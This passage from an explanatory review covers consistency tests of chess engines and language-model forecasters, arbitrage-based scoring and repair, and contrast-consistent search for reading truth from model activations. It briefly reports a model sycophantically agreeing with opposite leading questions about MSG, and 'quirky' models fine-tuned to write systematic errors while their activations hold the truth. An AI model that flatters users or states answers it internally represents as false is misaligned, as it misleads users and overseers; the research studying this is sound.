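| Play the engine's recommended move | The best move shouldn't change the expected result | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
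| Swap White's and Black's positions | It is the same game with the colours reversed | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first check used randomly generated positions. The researchers applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and kept the largest gap, so each had seven chances to fail. The other three checks used positions from master-level games. Some small gaps on the recommended-move check are legitimate, since a game becomes less uncertain as it goes on.

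The large gaps are harder to excuse, because a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Gaps that large appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, the engine put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. So superhuman skill doesn't guarantee consistent judgments, even on points a novice could check.

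Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check while changing how many positions the engine examined for each rating, and found fewer contradictions with more search. With no look-ahead, 11.2% of gaps were above 0.25, compared with 0.2% at the standard setting of 400 positions and 0.03% at 3,200. Making the search eight times larger cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a gap counted as a failure. The decline is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so if it continued, extra search would keep reducing the number of contradictions but never bring it to zero.

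Results for Stockfish, another top engine, also suggest that search matters. Fluri and colleagues compared two versions, one that rated positions with a neural network and one that used hand-written rules. To match the first version's playing strength, the second had to examine about 4.1 million positions per rating instead of 81,000, and it was generally more consistent. When the researchers cut its search to 81,000 positions, the share of positions where rotating or reflecting the board moved the rating by more than 0.5 rose from 0.4% to 6.9%. They treat this as slight evidence that search contributed more to consistency than the quality of the underlying ratings did.

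Random testing understates how many serious contradictions a deliberate search could find. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose ratings changed most when it rotated the board, and mixed and altered them over 20 generations. Against an engine searching 1,600 positions, it found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did. It found fewer rating changes above 0.05 overall (about 9% of positions, compared with 15% for random sampling) because it selected for the largest changes.

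### Early tests on forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues also tested early 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about the future. These models are long out of date, but most later work grew out of this experiment. The table gives the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
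| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst failures on negation came from missing the word "not". Randomness explains only part of the model's inconsistency on reworded questions. When the researchers asked it the same question four times in identical words, 6% of the tests were strong violations, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

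The researchers then tried to make the models more consistent by asking them to write down the opposite question first and consider both. GPT-4's strong violations on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The Bayes' rule increase amounts to only five of 51 sets of questions, and the researchers don't consider it significant. Still, the results don't suggest that prompting GPT-4 to respect one rule made it respect the others.

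The legal tests used two models, one of which predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions.

The other was GPT-3.5-turbo, which decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to ten altered versions of each, with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it treated a suspect more favourably when the record was worse. Most of these were moves to or from "undecided", and only ten were reversals between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did well here because each case consisted of a few simple facts, so it could apply a simple rule.

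### Pricing a contradiction

A score of 0.2 for negation and a score of 0.2 for Bayes' rule don't mean the same thing, so a developer can't sensibly add them up. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by measuring every violation in money. As with Andrews's L(p), the score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Andrews keeps the profit finite by limiting the stakes, whereas Paleka and colleagues let the price move as the trader buys and sells, as it would on a prediction market.

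The arbitrage metric V treats the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to r earns log r − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it is false. V is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee over a set of related claims.

For an event and its negation, the metric has an exact formula. Suppose the model gives the event a probability of p and its negation a probability of q. The trader moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, which do add up to one, and picks r so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That gives

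r / (1 − r) = √[ p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) ].

In other words, r is the average of p and 1 − q, the two estimates that the model has in effect given for the same event, except that the averaging is done on log-odds. The guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ].

| Event | Negation | V | L(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
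| 89% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Near 50%, doubling the gap makes V about four times larger, so small gaps have little effect on V. The same gap produces a much larger V near 0% and 100%. In both the second and fourth rows, the probabilities add up to a total ten points off 100%, and L(p) is the same, but V is nearly six times larger in the fourth. That seems reasonable, because 1% and 11% are very different estimates of a risk, while 40% and 50% are not. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure.

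A second metric tests whether noise could explain the violation. A forecaster who estimated each probability by simulating the world 400 times and counting how often the event occurred would also be slightly inconsistent. A model fails if its inconsistency is too large to be plausibly explained by this kind of sampling error. The two thresholds are close, since a forecast of 50% and 59% just passes and one of 50% and 60% fails.

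### Do more consistent forecasters forecast better?

To find out whether these scores are related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions whose answers had since become known. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 from news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They used GPT-4o to combine the questions into related sets, then used a language model to remove sets with faulty logic or absurd combinations. They asked eight models every question separately, testing most of the models both with and without written reasoning.

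The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For each of the ten checks, the table shows the correlation across forecasters between violations, measured by V, and the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with more violations tended to be less accurate.

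| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | p(A or B) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
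| AndOr | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

(ExpEvidence is the law of total probability, which Potash tested on newer models.)

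The checks vary widely in how well they predict accuracy. Cond predicts it well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, models that do better on Negation, the most obvious check, tend to be less accurate. This is possibly because a model can pass some checks by giving noncommittal answers. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks and fail only But, Cond and CondCond, the three with the highest correlations on the news questions.

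The researchers point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. As a comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, only a little lower than those for the combined arbitrage metric. The noise-based metric correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers also tested few forecasters and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

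Reasoning before answering did not make a model consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the Negation tests and 56% of the Paraphrase tests on the market questions. On the news questions, it failed Negation tests more often than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini (52% against 43%) but failed Cond tests less often (66% against 88%).

### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

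Computing V also produces a set of repaired probabilities, which are the prices at which the trader stops. Paleka and colleagues used these to build ArbitrageForecaster, a procedure that adjusts an existing model's forecasts. Given a question, it writes the related questions needed for a consistency check, asks the model all of them, computes the repaired probabilities and returns the one for the original question. The procedure uses no outcomes, so if it reliably improved accuracy, a developer could improve a forecaster without knowing the right answers.

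The repaired forecasts can still fail the check. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster averages the first two answers to get about 55% for the original question, and the second and third to get about 65% for the paraphrase, so the two forecasts still differ by about 10 points. One way to close the gap is to apply the procedure repeatedly to its own output. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers settle down, the violations shrink to zero. But using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further level multiplies that by 49. They estimated that one level would cost about $0.02 per question and four levels $2,500, even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini.

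They therefore tried only a few combinations with GPT-4o-mini. They nested Negation, Paraphrase and the two together up to four levels deep, and applied ExpEvidence up to four times in a row with a new related event each time. These are the average violations on the news questions after four rounds.

| Check | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and Paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
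| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| AndOr | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
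| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| All ten combined | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| **Brier score** | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the check it targeted. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve results on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. That is true in general, but the effects depended on which check was repaired. Repairing Negation nearly eliminated Negation violations, but it roughly doubled violations of But and Cond and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing ExpEvidence lowered the average violation on all nine other checks and made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Repairing Paraphrase mostly had the same effects.

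Removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse. The trader's profit is a guaranteed improvement in the total score over all the related questions, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps the answer to only one of them. For example, the repair changes a forecast of 60% for rain and 60% for dry weather to 50% for both. If it rains, the score on the dry question improves by 0.22 and the score on the rain question gets worse by 0.18. The total score improves, but someone who asked only about rain gets a worse forecast.

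That alone wouldn't make forecasts worse on average, since it could just as easily have stayed dry. They get worse on average if the second answer is much less reliable than the first, because the repair gives both equal weight. Suppose a model gives a sensible 10% chance that two events will both happen. Asked for the chance that they will not both happen, it mistakenly answers 40%, which implies a 60% chance that they will. Averaging 10% and 60% in log-odds gives 29%. If the model's forecast for one of the events on its own is 25%, the repaired forecast for both events is now higher than the forecast for that one, so a repair for Negation has created a violation of And.

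Errors like this would pull forecasts toward 50%, and the Negation column looks as if that happened. A constant forecast of 50% would pass all five checks that improved, and the three checks it would fail all got much worse. This is only a guess, since Paleka and colleagues don't report how individual forecasts moved.

Paraphrases are different, because there is no obvious reason for the second wording to be harder than the first. The model's errors on the two are then partly independent, and averaging removes some of them, just as it does across many writers. ExpEvidence brings in a second event that might be relevant, so the researchers had expected it to help broadly. But it also averages more answers, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the second event or the extra averaging. The gains in accuracy are small, come from one model and have no error bars in the published tables.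 Nearly all of the gain from ExpEvidence came in the first round.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen more recent models using L(p). They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges give 14 events to ask about, and they asked about each one in a separate session. In one especially bad case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, which is 3.3 points more than their sum.

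The most consistent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had an average L(p) of 0.002. The least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, had 0.199, about a hundred times as much. That is less consistent than forecasting a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of dry weather. The fifteen models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by L(p), with a rank correlation of 0.91.

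This link is stronger than the one in the earlier study's combined figures, but it may not carry over to other subjects. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, so the models' Brier scores probably depend mostly on how sensibly they turn past returns into probabilities, and contradictory figures are a direct sign of doing that badly. In a subject where accuracy depends more on factual knowledge, a model could be consistent but inaccurate because it lacks the facts. Some of the models may also have been trained on the outcomes, since their training data extends past the test dates. A model that had memorized the outcomes would look both accurate and perfectly consistent.

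Even GPT-OSS-120B was sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Its violations grew when Andrews and Sarkar told it the company's name, and grew more when they added a news headline. Giving it the number of past returns in each range reduced the violations, but telling it to count them itself increased violations a lot. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise violations tenfold. Questions about two stocks together also produced contradictions that didn't appear in questions about either stock alone.

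Training on outcomes can make a model more consistent as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on how the events turned out. They rewarded accuracy and calibration, not consistency, but report large improvements on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks for long-term forecasts. This suggests that consistency and accuracy are correlated at least partly because better forecasting makes models more consistent. It doesn't show whether making models more consistent also improves their forecasts, which is what a developer with no outcomes to train on needs to know.

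### What a passed test shows

An L(p) of zero guarantees coherence only on the questions tested. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to the set can raise L(p) but never lower it, so a model with a perfect score may still contradict itself on questions the test left out. GPT-OSS-120B's answers also changed so much with the prompt that a perfect score in one context is weak evidence of coherence in another.

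Passing a consistency test is stronger evidence when a model is unlikely to pass by accident. A model that refused bail to everyone, for example, would pass a test of whether it ever favours a suspect with a worse record. Checks such as Cond, which a model fails if it always gives the same answer, provide better evidence. So does a deliberate search for violations, like the one that found the worst failures in Leela.

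Passing a check is weaker evidence once a model has been trained on it, because the model may have learned to satisfy the check without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random during training, or training a second model to invent checks that the first is likely to fail. They have also published 3,000 checks built from questions about events up to 2028. Developers can score models on these checks today and learn in 2028 whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

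## Probing a model's activations for answers that agree with their negations

Consistency checks compare the answers a model writes, but a model that imitates people may repeat their misconceptions even if it has learned the facts. Those facts help it predict much other text, so its activations may represent the truth even when its answer is false.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to identify true answers from a model's activations without using any correct answers as labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite verdicts on the answers "yes" and "no" to the same question. CCS does not change the model's weights, so the model's outputs stay the same, including any contradictions.

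### How the search works

The developer needs a list of questions with two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals?", but doesn't need to know which answers are right. The search has five steps.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One text in this contrast pair is true and the other is false.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last word, so that each text becomes a long list of numbers, φ(x⁺) or φ(x⁻).
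3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" ones, and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones.
4. Attach a linear probe, a very small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a figure between 0 and 1. In symbols, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where φ̃ is the normalised activation, θ holds the weights, b is a constant and σ does the squeezing.
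5. Adjust θ and b until the probe's figures for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, have the lowest possible average loss.

Without the third step, the probe could learn to detect only whether a text ends in "Yes". Its outputs for each pair would then be perfectly opposite, but they would not indicate which answer is correct.

The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for the two texts don't add up to one. The second rewards confidence, because it is small only when at least one of those probabilities is near zero.

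| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss had only the first term, a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would get a perfect score and beat one that answered 0.9 and 0.2. If it had only the second, a probe could get a perfect score by calling every text false. But with both terms, the loss no longer measures incoherence alone. It is higher for 0.7 and 0.3, which are perfectly coherent, than for 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1.

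To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, its two estimates of the chance that the answer is yes. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which means yes unless the probe has yes and no reversed. Training can't rule this out, because a probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one, so their evaluation used a little outside information.

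They also suggest using conjunctions to avoid this. If one statement is true and another is false, the claim that both are true is false, so whichever side the probe puts that claim on must be the "false" side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### Better than the models' own answers, usually

Burns and colleagues tested their method on six language models, all small by today's standards, using ten datasets. The questions included whether a film review was positive, which of two topics an article covered, whether one sentence implied another and which ending suited a story. They compared the results with each model's zero-shot answers, the ones it assigned the higher probability when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adjusting these zero-shot answers so that each option came up half the time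 raised their average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

| Accuracy | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted zero-shot answers | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.1% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

(The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. CCS did much worse than T0's own answers, 77.6% against 90.5%.)

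CCS gained four points on average, but T5 accounts for more than half of the total gain, and accuracy fell on RoBERTa. The last row shows that the same simple kind of probe is far more accurate on the same activations when it is trained on the correct answers. Rewording the prompt changed CCS's accuracy about half as much as it changed the accuracy of the zero-shot answers.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the probe could be right when the model's text was wrong. They put several wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held more accurate information than the output. It is weaker evidence that the probe stays accurate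 when a model imitates falsehoods, because starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had much the same effect. The unfamiliar format may have confused the model more than the wrong answers did.

Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. So CCS wasn't just relying on features specific to each dataset.

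### Everything else that flips between yes and no

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model's activations besides truth would be consistent under negation. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the probe's training loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of sorting the questions.

The proof works with any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. The two values always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe's answer to "Are cats mammals?" depends only on the number of letters. With 20 questions there are about a million possible sets of answers, and for each set some probe has zero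 loss.

A second theorem shows that even an imperfect probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing the corrected loss. Wherever the probe gives an answer you don't want, you subtract both of its figures from one. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer and leaves the total equally far from one. The original loss would fall from 0.05 to 0.02 here, because it is unintentionally lower for pairs that add up to less than one. Farquhar and colleagues correct this first, after which the loss is 0.02 for both pairs.

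These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can only detect what the activations encode in a simple way, and they probably don't encode whether the number of letters is even. CCS could still find truth if it were the most prominent feature that flips between "Yes" and "No". But its success would then depend on which features are prominent in the model, and the loss gives no reason to expect truth to be one of them.

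### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then planted prominent features in the prompts. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

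Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the next experiment used a more realistic distraction, an opinion about the review. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on whether the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the review was actually positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in her opinion, rather than representing Alice's view as such.

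A third experiment showed Alice answering correctly about the topics of short texts, except when the topic was a company. She got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. The experiment never stated her opinion about the question at hand, but almost half of the CCS probes still got the company questions wrong, as Alice would, while doing well on the others. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers.

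This last result is the most worrying, if it holds up, because predicting human text requires a model to represent what many kinds of people believe, and the beliefs of a political party or a famous scientist are also roughly consistent under negation. But when Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried the experiment on three other models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, ordinary CCS stayed accurate. They did reproduce the problem with random words, and a weaker version of the one with Alice's stated opinion.

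According to Farquhar and colleagues, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. They too argue that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has found truth.

### How much the consistency rule contributes

One of the simpler methods tested by Burns and colleagues does not use the consistency rule. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which those differences vary most, called the first principal component. This method scored 70.1% on average and CCS scored 71.2%, so the CCS loss added about one percentage point. Scott Emmons, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, concluded that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs. If two texts differ only in whether they end in "Yes" or "No", and normalisation removes the effect of the word itself,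 truth is one of the main differences left.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested which of the two terms in the CCS loss mattered, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well.

| Accuracy | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
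| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

A probe can be trained almost as well without the consistency term, which penalizes contradictions, but it does need the confidence term, which was meant as a safeguard against answering 0.5. The confidence term does more than prevent that answer, because when Schouten and Bloem blocked the two ways a linear probe can end up answering 0.5 to everything, the consistency term still did badly on its own.

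Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve in directions where the activations hardly vary. The probe's probabilities there are all close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about one whether or not the probe has found truth. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs truth is often one of them. This pull also explains why the probe follows "Banana".

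Schouten and Bloem therefore propose to measure consistency relative to variation. In effect, one version looks for the direction θ that minimises

Σ (θ·x⁺ + θ·x⁻)² / Σ [ (θ·x⁺)² + (θ·x⁻)² ],

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations of a pair and the sums run over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the two texts always land at exactly opposite points, and 2 if they always land at the same point. A direction with little variation no longer gets a good score for free. Standard linear algebra finds the best direction exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a random start, and the accuracy is about the same as that of CCS.

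The same calculation also lists the next-best directions, which shows whether the data isolate a single feature. In COPA, a dataset about which of two causes or effects is more plausible, CCS was barely better than guessing, and two directions stood out from the rest. Schouten and Bloem read the examples that scored highest on the first and found that it separated bad events, such as "His guests went hungry", from good ones, such as "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. A developer without labels could notice the two candidates, but would have to read examples and guess which one was truth.

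### Repairs and harder tests

Laurito and colleagues explain how "Banana" can mislead the probe even though the word appears in both halves of a contrast pair and should cancel out. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "ends in Yes and contains Banana", as well as the separate features. Suppose that in some direction the "Yes" activation exceeds the "No" activation by 3 in prompts with "Banana" and by 1 in prompts with "Shed". The average gap is 2, so normalisation subtracts 2 and leaves +1 for "Banana" prompts and −1 for "Shed" prompts. The direction now looks like a perfect yes-or-no feature, although its sign depends only on which word was inserted.

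Their fix, Cluster-Norm, groups similar prompts and normalises each group separately. In the example, it would subtract 3 from one group and 1 from the other, so nothing would be left to mislead the probe. It forms the groups from the average of the two activations in each pair. A feature that flips between "Yes" and "No" should cancel in that average, so the normalisation shouldn't remove information about truth by mistake. When random words were inserted into film reviews, Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on correct answers.

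Laurito and colleagues say that their method, Cluster-Norm, can't separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else as knowing. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt said that a careful Professor Smith was answering. Cluster-Norm barely changed either score.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which this difference is measurable. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Probes trained on correct answers could recover the truth from the activations almost as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's, even though the models wrote Bob's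 errors. The activations therefore contained information about the truth that an unsupervised method might find.

The main test used hard questions in Bob's prompts. A score of 0% means a probe did about as well as one that has learned Bob's errors, and 100% means it did about as well as one that has learned Alice's answers.

| Training data for the probe | CCS | First principal component | Probe trained on correct answers |
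|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's easy questions | 54% | 54% | 75% |
| All questions, including Bob's | 15% | 36% | |

CCS recovered about half of the gap when it learned from easy questions that the model answered honestly. If it had worked on Alice's prompts, it also tended to keep tracking the truth on Bob's, whereas the supervised probes sometimes switched to his errors. But CCS nearly failed in the bottom row, where it was used as an unsupervised method is meant to be, on all the data at once with no one deciding which to trust. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods get no direct benefit from doing without labels.

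CCS also does poorly in newer comparisons. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with a search for labels that predict one another, which a later section covers. CCS scored 67% on grade-school maths and 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions, while the label search scored 77% and 91%. The CCS scores are for the layer and the reading of yes and no that worked best.

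In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 with data that more closely resemble real uses. One dataset contained statements by politicians and others, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods sorted them mainly by politics. They did the same when the prompt asked for political leaning, so their success on that question is little evidence that they were responding to the prompt.

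Burns and colleagues made sure that the two answers were equally common in their data. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an imbalance can make CCS fail. This is a problem for an unsupervised method, since balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues got more mixed results. CCS became significantly worse at judging maths solutions when all its training examples were correct, but to their surprise it did as well as usual or better when all were incorrect. No unsupervised method did well at picking out malicious computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe.

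### What a training target would have to satisfy

A developer could turn a probe into a training method by running it on many questions and fine-tuning the model to write the probe's answers. None of the experiments above did this with CCS, but they give a fair idea of what those answers would need to work as training labels.

The labels would have to be right in some of the cases where the model's written answers are wrong, though they needn't be more accurate overall. As Mallen and colleagues point out, a source can be useful if its errors differ from those of existing sources. But if the probe has learned to detect Alice's opinion, fine-tuning would teach the model to agree with Alice every time. Its answers might well contradict each other less but be further from the truth.

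The figures would also have to express uncertainty. CCS discourages this, because a forecaster who gives rain a well-calibrated 70% could lower the loss by claiming 100%. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no right answer, and found that the methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths. Changing the loss may not fix the figures. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, by Fry, Fallows and colleagues, tentatively reports higher accuracy with a different loss, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the resulting figures cluster around 0.5, which makes them hard to read as probabilities.

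Agreement with negations is also not enough for coherence. The averaging at the end of CCS makes the chances of yes and no add up to 100%, but the incoherent election forecast from earlier would pass that test too. A developer could add rules for conjunctions or conditional probabilities to remove more contradictions, and perhaps distractions like "Banana", which has no sensible conjunctions. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would single out the model's own knowledge, because the beliefs of a sensible simulated character would obey these rules too.

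Computing the labels once, from the original model, is probably safer than adding the CCS loss to the model's own training. While the model is fixed, a linear probe can use only features already in the activations. If training could change the activations too, the model could satisfy the loss by creating a new feature that flips between "Yes" and "No", even if that feature had nothing to do with the question. The letter-counting probe would then be a real possibility.

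Finally, a low loss is no evidence that the labels are good, so someone would have to detect bad labels another way. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure could stay hidden until it did serious damage, since people would use these methods where they can't check the answers. Planting a distractor is one test that needs no labels, because a probe that follows it can't be trusted. A second test uses some easy questions with known answers, which would at least show which side means "true". Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on the CCS loss and a set of easy labelled questions together, but this only partly solved the problems they had found.

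## Training a model to agree with itself across related questions

Running a probe does not change what a model writes, so a developer who wants the written answers to agree has to change the model's weights. The usual training objectives are poorly suited to this because they score one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with two leading questions about the flavouring MSG. The model agrees with a user who suggests that MSG is harmful, and advises against eating too much, but it also agrees with a user who suggests that MSG is safe. A rater who saw only one of these replies might well approve it, because noticing the contradiction requires comparing the two.

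### Scoring several answers together

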